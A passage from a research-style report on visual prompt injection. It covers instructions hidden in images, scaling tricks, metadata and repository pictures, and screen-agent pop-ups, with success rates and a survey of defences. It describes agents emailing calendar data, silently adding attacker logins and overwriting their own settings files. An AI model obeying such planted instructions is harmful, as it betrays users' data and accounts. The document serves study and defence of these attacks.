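Writing that a model can read does not always affect its behaviour. Chen and colleagues moved the instruction around the page, shrank it and made it fainter, changing one property at a time. The success rates for tool calls were:

| How the instruction appeared | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the page, full width, high contrast | 47% | 47% | 85% |
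| Centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Left side | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Right side | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| Letters 8 pixels high | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| Almost the colour of the page | 0% | 0% | 77% |

An attacker who targets Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 therefore needs a fairly conspicuous line at the top of the document, which a person looking at the picture could notice. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, tiny or nearly invisible writing worked almost as well. It is unclear whether the team repeated the full search for each variation. If they reused phrasings chosen for text at the top of the page, a new search might raise the lower figures.

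The older models varied in a similar way. Low contrast protected the Claude models in the cancer study but not GPT-4o. Nagaraja and colleagues found that instructions in the smallest letters never worked on GPT-4-turbo, while the same phrasings in letters three times as large succeeded in 38% of cases.

### What the adaptive rates measure

The 47% figure is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, not the chance that a given picture will succeed. For each case, Chen and colleagues queried the target model up to 1,600 times (50 rounds of 32 versions) and stopped at the first success. If each attempt had an independent 0.04% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 47% of cases (1 − 0.9996¹⁶⁰⁰).

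The attempts were not independent, because each round built on the last, and other results suggest that the successes were more than luck. The team took phrasings that had worked, placed them on different documents with different questions, and tested them on the same model. Lucky one-off successes would have almost disappeared, but the phrasings still triggered the exact tool call in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, about two-thirds of the original rates.

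Phrasings found by attacking Claude Opus 4.7 also worked on the other companies' models, in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who knows neither the victim's question nor which chatbot the victim uses can therefore still expect some successes, although the team tested transfer across questions and across models separately and gives no rate for both together. Written instructions transferred far better than optimised pixels in this test, presumably because all the models can read text.

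Successful attacks took a median of 17 rounds of searching for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12 for GPT-5.5, which amounts to several hundred queries per case, but only one round for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who wants to reach many people could need fewer queries per target by reusing one phrasing.

In these tests on commercial models, the document was part of the user's own message, as when someone uploads a file to a chatbot. An agent may instead receive a picture from a tool, for example a screenshot of a web page. Chen and colleagues did not test this case, but they expect the attack to work less well because developers train models to give tool output less authority than the user's message.

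## Pictures that look different to the person and to the model

A user who looks at a scanned document before uploading it may notice a conspicuous instruction at the top and recognize the attack. To avoid this, an attacker can try to hide the instruction from the user but not from the model. The writing may be too faint or small for a person to notice, or it may become legible only after software has processed the picture. It may also sit outside the picture, in a file name or description that the application sends with it.

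### Writing too faint or small to notice

The hidden letters in Riley Goodside's white square were slightly off-white. Letters that exactly matched the background would have been invisible to the model too, because the encoder can detect a letter only if its pixel values differ from those around it. A difference of 3 on the 255-step scale is hard to see on a screen but can be enough for the model to detect the letters.

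Documents differ from pictures because an application may extract the text of a PDF without its colours or layout, as Vivian (2026) points out in *AI 黑魔法（10）*, a Chinese-language blog post on AI security. White type then reaches the model as ordinary characters. People already try this. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes a motion filed in Connecticut in July 2026, in which a man suing a surgery group had scattered instructions to AI models in three-point white type. He was later sanctioned. The article also cites a study that found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés.

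Those cases show that people hide instructions in documents, but not that the same trick works in photographs. Low contrast also makes text harder to read for a model that works from pixels, and in the September 2026 re-test, almost invisible writing failed completely on two of the three commercial models.

### Writing that appears when the picture shrinks

Resizing a picture can make an instruction in it much clearer to the model. Suppose an application reduces a picture from 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 500 by 500. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block and discards the other 15. The model therefore sees only 250,000 of the original 4,000,000 pixels, or 6.25%. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can use them for a message and leave the rest as a harmless-looking picture.

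If the surviving pixel of some blocks in a white area is black, the model receives solid black there. A person looking at the full picture sees tiny, widely spaced dots that blend into a pale grey. Each of these blocks averages 239 out of 255 (255 × 15/16), where 255 is white.

Other methods compute each new pixel from several original ones, so the attacker has to change more of the original image. A simple form of bilinear resizing averages the four pixels nearest to the sampling point, while full averaging uses all 16.

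| Method, reducing each side to a quarter | Share of pixels that count | Block average in the original when the model receives black |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 6.25% | 239 (pale grey) |
| Simple bilinear | 25% | 191 (light grey) |
| Average of the whole block | 100% | 0 (black) |

If resizing averages every pixel in a block, the model can receive black only when the whole block is black, which a person can also see. Bicubic resizing uses the 16 pixels around each sampling point but gives some much more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate the changes on those pixels. Using many pixels therefore does not by itself make a resizing method safe.

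The underlying effect is called aliasing. If a pattern repeats every four pixels and software samples it every four pixels, each sample lands on the same part of the pattern and the rest is lost. Reconstructing a pattern reliably requires more than two samples per repetition, according to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. Many programs blur a picture slightly before shrinking it. This step, called anti-aliasing, removes most of the detail that an attacker would exploit.

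A larger reduction also gives the attacker more room. With nearest-neighbour sampling, shrinking the same 2,000-pixel square to the 336 by 336 pixels that LLaVA-1.5 accepts would keep only 2.8% of the pixels, while OpenAI's reduction from 2048 by 2048 to 1600 by 1600 would keep 61%. Models that accept larger pictures are therefore probably harder to attack this way, unless the application shrinks the picture before the model's own software receives it.

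Scaling attacks are older than multimodal chatbots. Earlier computer-vision systems usually required pictures of one fixed size, and researchers used the resizing step to make those systems misclassify pictures or to slip manipulated examples into their training data. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the later chatbot attack to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany on using image scaling to attack machine learning. The earlier attacks typically hid a different picture, but attackers could hide written instructions once models were able to read and follow them.

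### The August 2025 demonstration

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that image-scaling attacks worked on commercial products. In the demonstration, a user uploaded an apparently harmless picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. After the software shrank the picture, the model read an instruction in it, took data from the user's Google Calendar and emailed the data to the attacker.

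The theft depended on how Gemini CLI was set up. The user had connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and email. The team used the default configuration for that connection, which approved every tool call automatically, so when the model obeyed the hidden instruction, Gemini CLI emailed the calendar data without requesting the user's approval. The tool also showed no preview of the reduced picture.

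Trail of Bits also reports successful scaling attacks on Gemini's website, its programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's tool for developers) and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. The post describes data theft only for Gemini CLI. Vertex AI Studio showed the original picture rather than the reduced version, so the user could look at it and still miss the instruction.

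The team first had to work out how each product resized pictures, since software libraries implement the same method differently. This makes the attack harder to reuse than a plainly written instruction. Text hidden in a picture made for one product may not appear on another, and a change in the resizing software could break the attack even if the model stays the same. In the team's example of bicubic resizing, the picture also needed large dark areas, which turned red when the picture shrank and made the black letters visible.

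Trail of Bits released a tool called Anamorpher that produces such pictures, so other researchers can check the method. The post shows that the attack can work on these products, but it gives no success rates or numbers of attempts and does not include a response from Google. Its claim that the problem extends "far beyond" the products listed is plausible, since resizing is common, but the post names no others.

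Resizing is only one of the steps that can change a picture before it reaches the model. The abstract of the team's talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), also mentions dithering, in which software imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. Cropping can create a simpler mismatch. If a chat window displays only the middle of a tall picture but sends the whole file, an instruction near the edge can go unnoticed without any specially altered pixels.

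### File names, descriptions and metadata

Sometimes the instruction is in text attached to the image rather than in the pixels. Image files can contain text fields for a title, a caption or the photographer's name, and web pages often attach a description for people who use screen readers. A person looking at the picture normally sees none of this. If an application copies one of these fields into the prompt, the model receives it as typed text and doesn't have to read it from the picture.

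OpenAI and Anthropic say that their models do not process a file's metadata, but an application built on those models can extract the metadata and add it to the prompt. Vivian writes that some systems send the picture together with its file name, metadata and any text that a separate program has recognised. Vivian names no affected product and reports no test of this channel, so the post supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common the problem is.

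The evidence is better for hidden text around pictures on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Pages there use Markdown, a format in which an image appears as a link with a description beside it. GitHub turns this into a formatted page that hides some of the text. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), most AI agents on GitHub receive the raw Markdown, including the hidden text.

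By the definition used here, an instruction in a file name is an ordinary text injection that travels with a picture, since nobody has placed it in the picture itself. It is also the easiest of these problems to fix. The application can discard fields it doesn't need, whereas it can't discard the pixels and still answer a question about the picture. (Metadata can also reveal where someone took a photograph, which is a privacy problem rather than an injection.)

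### Pictures in code repositories

In July 2026, two groups demonstrated attacks on coding assistants, which read a project's files and write or change its code. These files, stored in a repository, often include pictures such as diagrams and screenshots. An assistant may open a picture during a task even if the programmer never does.

DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells security products for AI systems, announced one of these attacks, called InkJect. The attacker puts a picture containing instructions in a public repository, and the user asks a model to build something using that repository as a reference. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. DeepKeep says the model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access, and didn't mention this to the developer.

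The company lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. It says that success rates "varied across models" but publishes no figures, so readers can't tell from the announcement how often the attack succeeded.

DeepKeep also makes the stronger claim that models accept instructions in a picture that they would refuse in text. This is the same alignment gap, applied to injections instead of jailbreaks, but the announcement gives no success rate for either text or pictures. The company says that little more than a single academic paper has examined this kind of attack. That is hard to accept, unless the company means only repository images, since the studies of cancer scans and road signs had both appeared in 2025.

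DeepKeep gives no figures in the announcement, but it reports that slanted or distorted writing defeated OCR-based scanners while the models could still read it. A person might see the writing perfectly well, and the mismatch is then between the model and the security software meant to check its input.

The other attack, Ghostcommit, came from Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. As Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains, the attacker puts instructions in an image and refers to that image in AGENTS.md, a text file that tells coding assistants how to work on a project. The assistant follows the instructions during a later task. NSFOCUS reports that the attack can steal the entire contents of a .env file, where programmers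 often keep passwords and access keys.

Ghostcommit exploits a gap in how people and software review code. A reviewer usually reads the changed lines of text and may not open an added image, so even large black letters in it could go unnoticed. The delay also separates the theft from the change that made it possible. Malwarebytes calls the attack a proof of concept, meaning it can work under some conditions. The figure of 6,480 pull requests (proposed code changes) that NSFOCUS mentions comes from a survey of 300 active public repositories and is not a count of attempted attacks.

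### What hiding an instruction costs the attacker

A hidden instruction works only if the model can read it and then obeys it. As with jailbreaks, a model that fails to read the instruction has not shown that it would resist it. Eric (2026), in the Chinese-language blog post *多模態注入*, distinguishes the two steps in a small experiment with 20 runs on synthetic pictures. He predicted beforehand only that the information in the pictures would reach the model, and treated obedience as a separate result.

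Faint writing is difficult to hide from the person while keeping it readable to the model, because lowering the contrast for one lowers it for the other. Scaling largely avoids this problem. In the nearest-neighbour example, the person sees a difference of 16 steps between the pale grey and white, while the model receives the full difference of 255. Scaling could in principle restore an attack that fails on a given model because of low contrast. It can't make the model more likely to follow the instruction, though, and most instructions in plain view already fail on current commercial models. The attacker also has to fit the message into the reduced picture in letters large enough for the model to read.

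Placing a picture where nobody looks takes less effort than manipulating pixels, because the text can stay large and clear and the attacker doesn't need to know how any product resizes images. This may make it the more practical approach against coding assistants.

### Why a preview helps only in part

Trail of Bits recommends that applications limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. This only works if the limit is low enough that the model provider doesn't shrink the picture later. If an application has to transform a picture, Trail of Bits recommends that it show the user the version the model receives, even in command-line tools.

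A preview of the resized image can expose an instruction that appears when the image is scaled, as long as it shows the actual output of the resizing software. It does little to reveal faint writing, and it shows no file names or metadata unless the application lists them separately. The preview can also look like an ordinary photograph and still contain adversarial pixel changes.

A preview also helps only if the user looks at it. The developer in DeepKeep's test asked for a web page and had no reason to inspect every picture in the repository. An assistant that opens dozens of files during a task would have to stop for each image, and most users would probably soon approve them without looking. Asking the user to confirm the action can therefore be more useful than showing the input image. A user who overlooks pale letters may still notice that the assistant is about to email a calendar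 to a stranger. Trail of Bits calls secure system design the strongest defence and says that text in an image should not be able to trigger sensitive tool calls without the user's explicit confirmation.

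## What an injected picture can do when the chatbot has tools

When a model follows an injected instruction, the harm depends on what the model can read and do. Trail of Bits could steal calendar entries through a picture only because Gemini CLI could open the calendar and send email. In a chatbot without those tools, the same hidden instruction could have changed little besides the answer.

### From a false answer to a lasting change

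If a chatbot can only answer questions, an injected picture can make it give a false answer. The user may then buy the wrong kettle, or a doctor may miss a tumour.

An injection can also make the model disclose private information it has already received, such as earlier messages or a stored profile. The answer normally goes to the user, who already knows these details. The leak does harm when someone else can read the output, for example in a public chat channel or a form on a website. Chen and colleagues counted a leaked private detail as a success, so they measured whether the model disclosed it, not whether an attacker obtained it.

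A model with tools can send a message, buy something or delete a file. Chen and colleagues used simulated tools and tried to trigger calls that included paying a bill from a bank account and giving a guest access to a smart lock.

An injected picture has the longest-lasting effects when the model can change its own memory or settings. Normally, the picture stops affecting the model when the conversation ends. But if the model saves the attacker's instruction in a file it reads every time it starts, the instruction can affect later tasks unrelated to the picture.

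Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, who says that the impact "scales with AI privilege" and that a browser AI that can only summarise is low-risk. This rule is sensible for data theft and unwanted actions, but the cancer scans show that it doesn't hold for every false answer. Rehberger's cartoon also caused a conversation to leak, even though the chatbot had no obvious tool for sending anything.

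### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data. The model has access to private data, takes in text or images that an attacker may control, and can send information out. Sending can be as simple as loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click.

Suppose a man uploads a picture of a receipt from an online shop to an assistant and asks it to add the total to his expenses. The assistant can search his mailbox and open web pages. The seller has printed an instruction on the receipt for AI assistants to find the latest password-reset email and open an address on the seller's server with the reset link added to the end.

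If the model follows the line, it searches the mailbox, and the email it finds enters the same sequence of tokens as the receipt and the man's question. The model then opens the address, and the seller's server records the full address, including the reset link. The assistant reports the correct total, so the man has no reason to suspect anything.

Without access to the mailbox, the assistant would have no reset link to steal. If it could not open web addresses or send messages, it might still read the email, but it could show the link only to the man. If he uploaded only receipts he had written himself, they would contain no hostile instruction.

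The man may not need to upload anything, because anyone can email him a picture. An assistant that reads and sends email therefore meets all three conditions with one tool.

This theft is harder than the single tool call that Chen and colleagues tested, because the model has to make two calls and the second must contain a link the seller has never seen. If the first call succeeded half the time, and the second succeeded in half of those cases, the seller would get the link a quarter of the time.

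The three conditions apply only to data theft. To make an assistant delete files or buy something, an attacker needs a malicious picture and the right tool, but doesn't need access to private data or a way to send it out.

Willison says that vendors promptly fixed almost all the data-theft flaws that researchers reported, usually by blocking the way data was sent out. Those fixes don't protect users who themselves connect tools from several suppliers. One supplier may provide access to the mailbox and another a way to send data out, and neither controls the combination.

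### Why agents that use a screen are more exposed

A person who uploads a receipt chooses which picture the model receives. When an agent operates a screen, however, software takes a screenshot, the model decides where to click or what to type, and the software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. A task with 15 steps may therefore involve 15 pictures, and the user may see none of them.

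Strangers supply much of what appears in these pictures, including advertisements, product photos, comments and emails. An attacker can reach the agent by buying an advertisement on a shopping site or opening a shop there, without having to break into the site.

The agent may also have access to the user's accounts. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI assistant. The user took a screenshot of a web page and asked the assistant about it. The page contained instructions to misuse the assistant's browser tools, written in faint blue on a yellow background that a person would hardly notice.

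Browsers normally stop one website from reading what another site shows a logged-in user. This protection doesn't help when the assistant moves between sites, because it acts with the user's logins. An instruction on a forum page could in principle lead it to open the user's email or bank account.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and they report no success rate. They also couldn't tell whether Comet's model read the pixels itself or received text from a separate OCR program.

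### Pop-ups that agents click

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that an experienced person would ignore. The tests used 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy website tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some worked from screenshots alone, while others also received numbered labels on the screen and a text description of its elements.

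In one study, a pop-up appeared whenever the agent's screen had room. It contained a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click and a fake "OK" button. The agents clicked on it in 86% of the steps in which it appeared, and the average share of tasks they completed fell from about 35% to 18%. Nothing happened after a click, so the study didn't measure how much damage such an attack could do.

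The 86% also assumes that the attacker knows what the user has asked for. Zhang and colleagues tried two alternatives, using GPT-4 Turbo for the desktop tasks and GPT-4o for the websites:

| What the pop-up showed | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, with labels and text | Websites, with labels and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| False virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
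| Request guessed from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

An advertiser rarely knows the user's request, so the lower two rows are closer to a real attack. Even in those rows, the pop-up gave the agent the screen position or label number to click. When the pop-up showed the real request but said only to click "here", the rate for the screenshot agent fell from 93.3% to 11.3%, apparently because the model had trouble locating the pop-up.

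A low click rate per step can still be serious over a whole task. In one test, the team reminded GPT-4 Turbo at every step to ignore pop-ups, then shortened the pop-up's instruction to get around the reminder. The agent clicked in 10.4% of steps, but it clicked at least once in 44% of tasks. If every step had the same independent chance of a click, the chance of at least one click would be about 42% over five steps (1 − 0.896⁵) and 81% over the maximum of 15. The clicks were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

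Some agents wrote a sensible plan that didn't mention the pop-up, then clicked the pop-up anyway. Someone who checked only the written plan would have missed the attack.

### From a click to a completed theft

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents did after reading a planted instruction. Its 306 test cases used working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the user gave the agent an ordinary task, such as buying the cheapest glasses or summarising the news. The attacker's instruction appeared in a pop-up advertisement, a chat message or an email. For example, the attacker might tell the agent to find a file with bank details and copy the details into a form. In 55% of cases, the attacker wanted both a data leak and an unauthorised action, such as changing a file.

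The computer-use agents could control a whole machine, including its files, while the browser-use agents could operate only websites. Three language models judged by majority vote whether an agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had finished. Their verdicts on completion matched human labels in 95% of the cases checked. The table gives the share of attacks that the agents carried out in full, averaged over three runs:

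| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Browser use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser use, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser use, GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
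| Browser use, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser use, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser use, DeepSeek V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

Browser-use agents could also read the injected instruction in the page's code, so their high rates don't measure visual injection alone. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for computer-use agents partly to Anthropic's built-in defences. But the two kinds of agent also ran different test cases, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those defences. When both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the computer-use agent was far safer on Amazon but more vulnerable on Messenger.

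Agents often started the attacker's task without finishing it. GPT-4o attempted it in 94.7% of the BBC cases and completed it in 49.1%. An unfinished attack can still cause harm, for example if the agent uploads a private file but fails to delete the original as instructed.

The user's own task strongly affected how often the model attempted the attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.7% of cases when it had to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when it only had to summarise them. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something seems more plausible when the model is already writing messages. If so, asking for a summary is safer than asking for replies, even when the agent has the same tools for both.

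Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these rates describe earlier screen agents. Chen and colleagues' September 2026 test included plain instructions modelled on those in VPI-Bench. The instructions in this test rarely worked on newer commercial models, but they appeared in scanned documents, so the test didn't measure how often current agents obey similar text on a live screen.

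### Changing an assistant's settings through a chat channel

Chen and colleagues also tried to make a lasting change to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine and answers through chat services. In their scenario, the owner has connected it to a public Discord channel, and the attacker is a stranger in that channel. OpenClaw gives the model standing instructions not to obey outside content and marks strangers' messages as untrusted.

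Most of the evidence comes from a simulation of this set-up with 100 attack goals. For each goal, the attack had to make the model use OpenClaw's file-writing tool to overwrite a settings file with a sentence that permitted something previously forbidden, such as running commands from a certain website. An attack counted as successful only if the tool call was exact and the model wrote nothing else, since a stray reply in the channel might alert somebody.

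| Simulated attack | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0% | 32% |
| Text and image | 90% | 100% |

The text-only attack was not a weak comparison, because an attacking model revised the wording over as many as 1,600 steps. The combined attack used a fixed, fairly basic message and revised only the image. Adding the image clearly made a large difference, but the team didn't test the image without the message, so it's unclear whether the image would have been enough by itself.

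OpenClaw loads its settings files into the system prompt each time it starts. If the model overwrites one of these files with text from an attacker's picture, that text becomes part of the instructions the model is supposed to trust most. It stays there until someone changes or removes it, even if the attacker deletes the original messages from the channel.

The team also ran one live test on an OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro and connected to Discord. An image from the simulation, sent with a text message, made the agent overwrite a settings file. When the attacker then asked it to download and run a malicious script, it did so without the usual security prompts. The attack can therefore work outside the simulation, but one test can't establish how often it succeeds, and the team reports no live test with GPT-5.5.

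### Copying a private picture collection

Some chatbots search a private collection before they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026), in *Walking the Embedding Space*, studied a version that returns pictures. A hospital might use one to show doctors scans similar to those they upload. The system finds the closest match in its collection, gives both pictures to an image generator and returns the result.

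The attacker here is the user, and the victims are the collection's owner and perhaps the people in it. Under this report's definitions, the attack is closer to a jailbreak than to a visual prompt injection, although it uses the same kind of planted writing.

The attacker starts with his own pictures from the same field. He adds faint writing that tells the generator to reproduce the picture it has retrieved, and types a harmless request. He then blends one of his own pictures with one he has already recovered and submits the result. The blend usually lies between the two originals in the encoder's vector space, so the search may return a new picture. If a recovered picture keeps leading to duplicates, he uses it less often.

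Jica and colleagues sent 2,500 queries to each system. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as the generator, the results were:

| Collection | Size | Different pictures retrieved | Retrieved without blending or feedback | Copies, by matching features | Copies, by matching pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 79,793 | 909 | 263 | 593 | 264 |
| Documents | 10,537 | 1,043 | 187 | 566 | 318 |
| General web pictures | 14,154 | 631 | 354 | 416 | 98 |

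The attack therefore reached about 1% of the radiology collection and 10% of the documents. Several hundred real patient scans would still be a serious leak. But the number of copies counted depends heavily on the measure used. The measure based on features such as edges and corners also matched 5% to 13% of unrelated pairs, so its counts are upper limits. The generator sometimes copied the attacker's own picture instead of the retrieved one.

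The attack worked about as well with the instruction in the picture as in the typed message. In a shorter test of 500 queries per collection, it recovered 585 different pictures with the instruction in the image and 607 with the instruction in the text. A filter that checks only typed text would therefore miss the image version. Jica and colleagues did not test any filters that check images.

The researchers built all the systems themselves from public data, without the safeguards a commercial service might have, and ran each configuration once. The collections paired pictures with text, but the attack recovered only the pictures. They suggest that an attacker could also plant such a picture for someone else to submit. The copied scan would then go to that person, and the attacker would still need a way to obtain it.

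### The record of real incidents

A limited web search found no confirmed case in which an instruction in a picture harmed a real user, though such cases may exist. Researchers carried out the attacks on Gemini CLI, Comet and OpenClaw as demonstrations. Willison's list of data-theft flaws, which covers 17 products from April 2023 to June 2025, also describes what could have happened and identifies no victims.

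People plant instructions for AI agents in the text of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched for such instructions, drawing on a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month. Google says the text it found would manipulate AI systems "if successful", though some of it was harmless pranks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Forcepoint found ten planted instructions with more serious aims, including financial fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys. Neither report shows that an agent followed the instructions and harmed its user.

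These surveys provide little evidence about pictures, because a search of page text can't find an instruction that exists only in pixels, and Google left out social media, where people post many images. Victims may also fail to notice an attack, as in the case of the man with the lamp, who would have seen only the correct total.

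## Defences, and how to read their success rates

A picture passes through several stages before a chatbot acts on it, and developers can place a defence at each one. Software can alter the picture before the model receives it, or extract any text in it for inspection. Developers can also restrict the model's tools, check its answers and train it to favour the user's instructions. Refusing to identify people and altering photographs for privacy are instead meant to protect the people shown. Most published defences do well against the attacks their inventors tried, but far fewer survive an attacker who knows about them, and the published rates are easy to misread.

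### Altering the picture

An adversarial image relies on precise pixel values, so even a crude change can make it fail. An application can re-save the image as a low-quality JPEG, shrink and re-enlarge it, or add random noise. These steps take little computation and work with any model.

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tested noise as a defence on Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. They attached text to one side of each picture, telling the model to ignore its other instructions and print a random string. With noise, the model printed the string in 7.6% of cases, down from 25.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about clean pictures also fell, from 49.6% to 46.8%. On clean video clips, accuracy fell much further, from 37.6% to 23.3%.

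Randomised smoothing goes further by running the model on many noisy copies of a picture and keeping the most common answer. This suits a classifier that picks one label from a list, but votes are harder to count for a chatbot because it can phrase the same answer in many ways. Each copy also needs another run of the model. Lu and colleagues tested noise without voting, so their result is only indirect evidence about smoothing.

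A more elaborate method, diffusion-based purification, cleans a picture by adding noise and then having an image generator remove it. Another method blanks out the 5% of image tokens with the most influence on the output. In *AVERT*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested both on four open models against pictures optimised to force a chosen output. Both methods stopped nearly every attack but made ordinary answers worse. Regenerating a picture can erase fine print, and blanking out tokens can remove the part the user asked about.

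An image editor can also paint over suspicious text. Lu and colleagues found that this reduced the attack success rate on pictures to zero and barely affected ordinary answers. But it added about 13 seconds per picture and more than nine minutes per video clip.

Blurring and noise offer less protection against written instructions than against fragile pixel patterns. If an attacker's text is as large as the print on a receipt, a blur that makes the text unreadable also makes the receipt unreadable. Shrinking an image can even reveal text that a scaling attack has hidden in it.

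### Extracting the writing

An OCR program can extract the text from an image. The application can then delete suspicious lines or give the text to the model labelled as untrusted. This restores some of the separation between instructions and data that a VLM lacks.

Scanning pictures for text adds a processing step for each one. It doesn't stop pixel changes that contain no letters, and a scanner that looks for commands will let through a false readout on a surgical video because the readout isn't a command. The scanner may also fail to read slanted or distorted writing that the VLM can read. Answering the question usually still requires giving the VLM the original picture, so the injected instruction reaches it anyway.

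### Seven simple defences on three models

In their September 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested seven defences on pictures their adaptive attack had already produced to trigger tool calls. Two defences added an instruction to the system prompt. One told the model to treat text in pictures as data, and the other told it to call a tool only when the user explicitly asked. Two others altered the picture, either by heavy JPEG compression or by halving its resolution and then restoring it.

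In the remaining three versions, another model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the writing from the picture, and the target model received both the text and the picture. In two of these, GPT-5-mini left out anything that looked like an injection, and one of the two added a warning not to follow instructions found only in the picture. In the third, GPT-5-mini kept all the text, and the application placed a notice before and after it saying not to follow instructions inside it.

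| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat the picture as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Resolution halved and restored | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, filtered | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Extracted text, filtered, with warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
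| Extracted text, unfiltered, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Each model had a different best defence. A developer who tested only GPT-5.5 would choose to halve the image resolution, which cut the attack's success rate to 4%, but left it at 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Halving the resolution blurs writing and makes it harder to read, much as small letters do, and small letters had also weakened the attack on GPT-5.5 far more than on Gemini. An attacker could try to get around the blur by writing in larger letters.

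The prompt about tools barely affected GPT-5.5, although it described the attack's typical opening as an example of what to ignore. On Gemini, the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 18%.

On all three models, marking the extracted text with a warning but not filtering it worked better than filtering it without a warning. Filtering removes the instruction from the extracted text but leaves it in the picture, where the model can still read it. The warning may help more because it tells the model how to treat text in the picture.

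Some of these reductions may have little to do with the defence. The 47% and 85% rates count an attack as successful if it worked once during a long search, and a picture that worked once may fail the next time even with no defence. Chen and colleagues do not report a success rate for showing the same pictures again without a defence. But on Gemini, moving successful phrasings to other documents alone lowered the rate to 56%. Halving the resolution, which left the rate at 57%, may therefore not have protected Gemini at all.

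The trial used 100 cases per model, so the difference between 3% and 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 is three cases. Chen and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to any of the defences, and they do not report how the defences affect ordinary use. Blurring a scan, for example, might well lead to more wrong answers about the document itself.

### Teaching the model whose instructions count

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user's message, then material from websites and tools. A model that follows this ranking can read out an instruction on a web page without obeying it. In a post about Claude's use of browsers, Anthropic describes one way to train this, in which the model encounters injections in simulated web pages and receives a reward when it recognises them and refuses to comply.

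An uploaded picture arrives as part of the user's own message, so ranking instructions by source would give any text in the picture the user's authority, unless training also teaches the model to treat pictures differently. A model can also be too distrustful. In the robot and image-editing tests, GPT-5 followed no misleading signs, but it also ignored nearly all the helpful ones.

Lu and colleagues compared training with two defensive prompts and with activation steering, a method that changes the model's internal numbers while it answers:

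| Defence on Qwen2-VL-7B | Injected instruction carried out | User's question answered correctly, picture with injection | User's question answered correctly, clean picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% |
| General warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Order to ignore instructions in the picture | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% |
| Training on injected examples | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
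| Activation steering (ARGUS) | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% |

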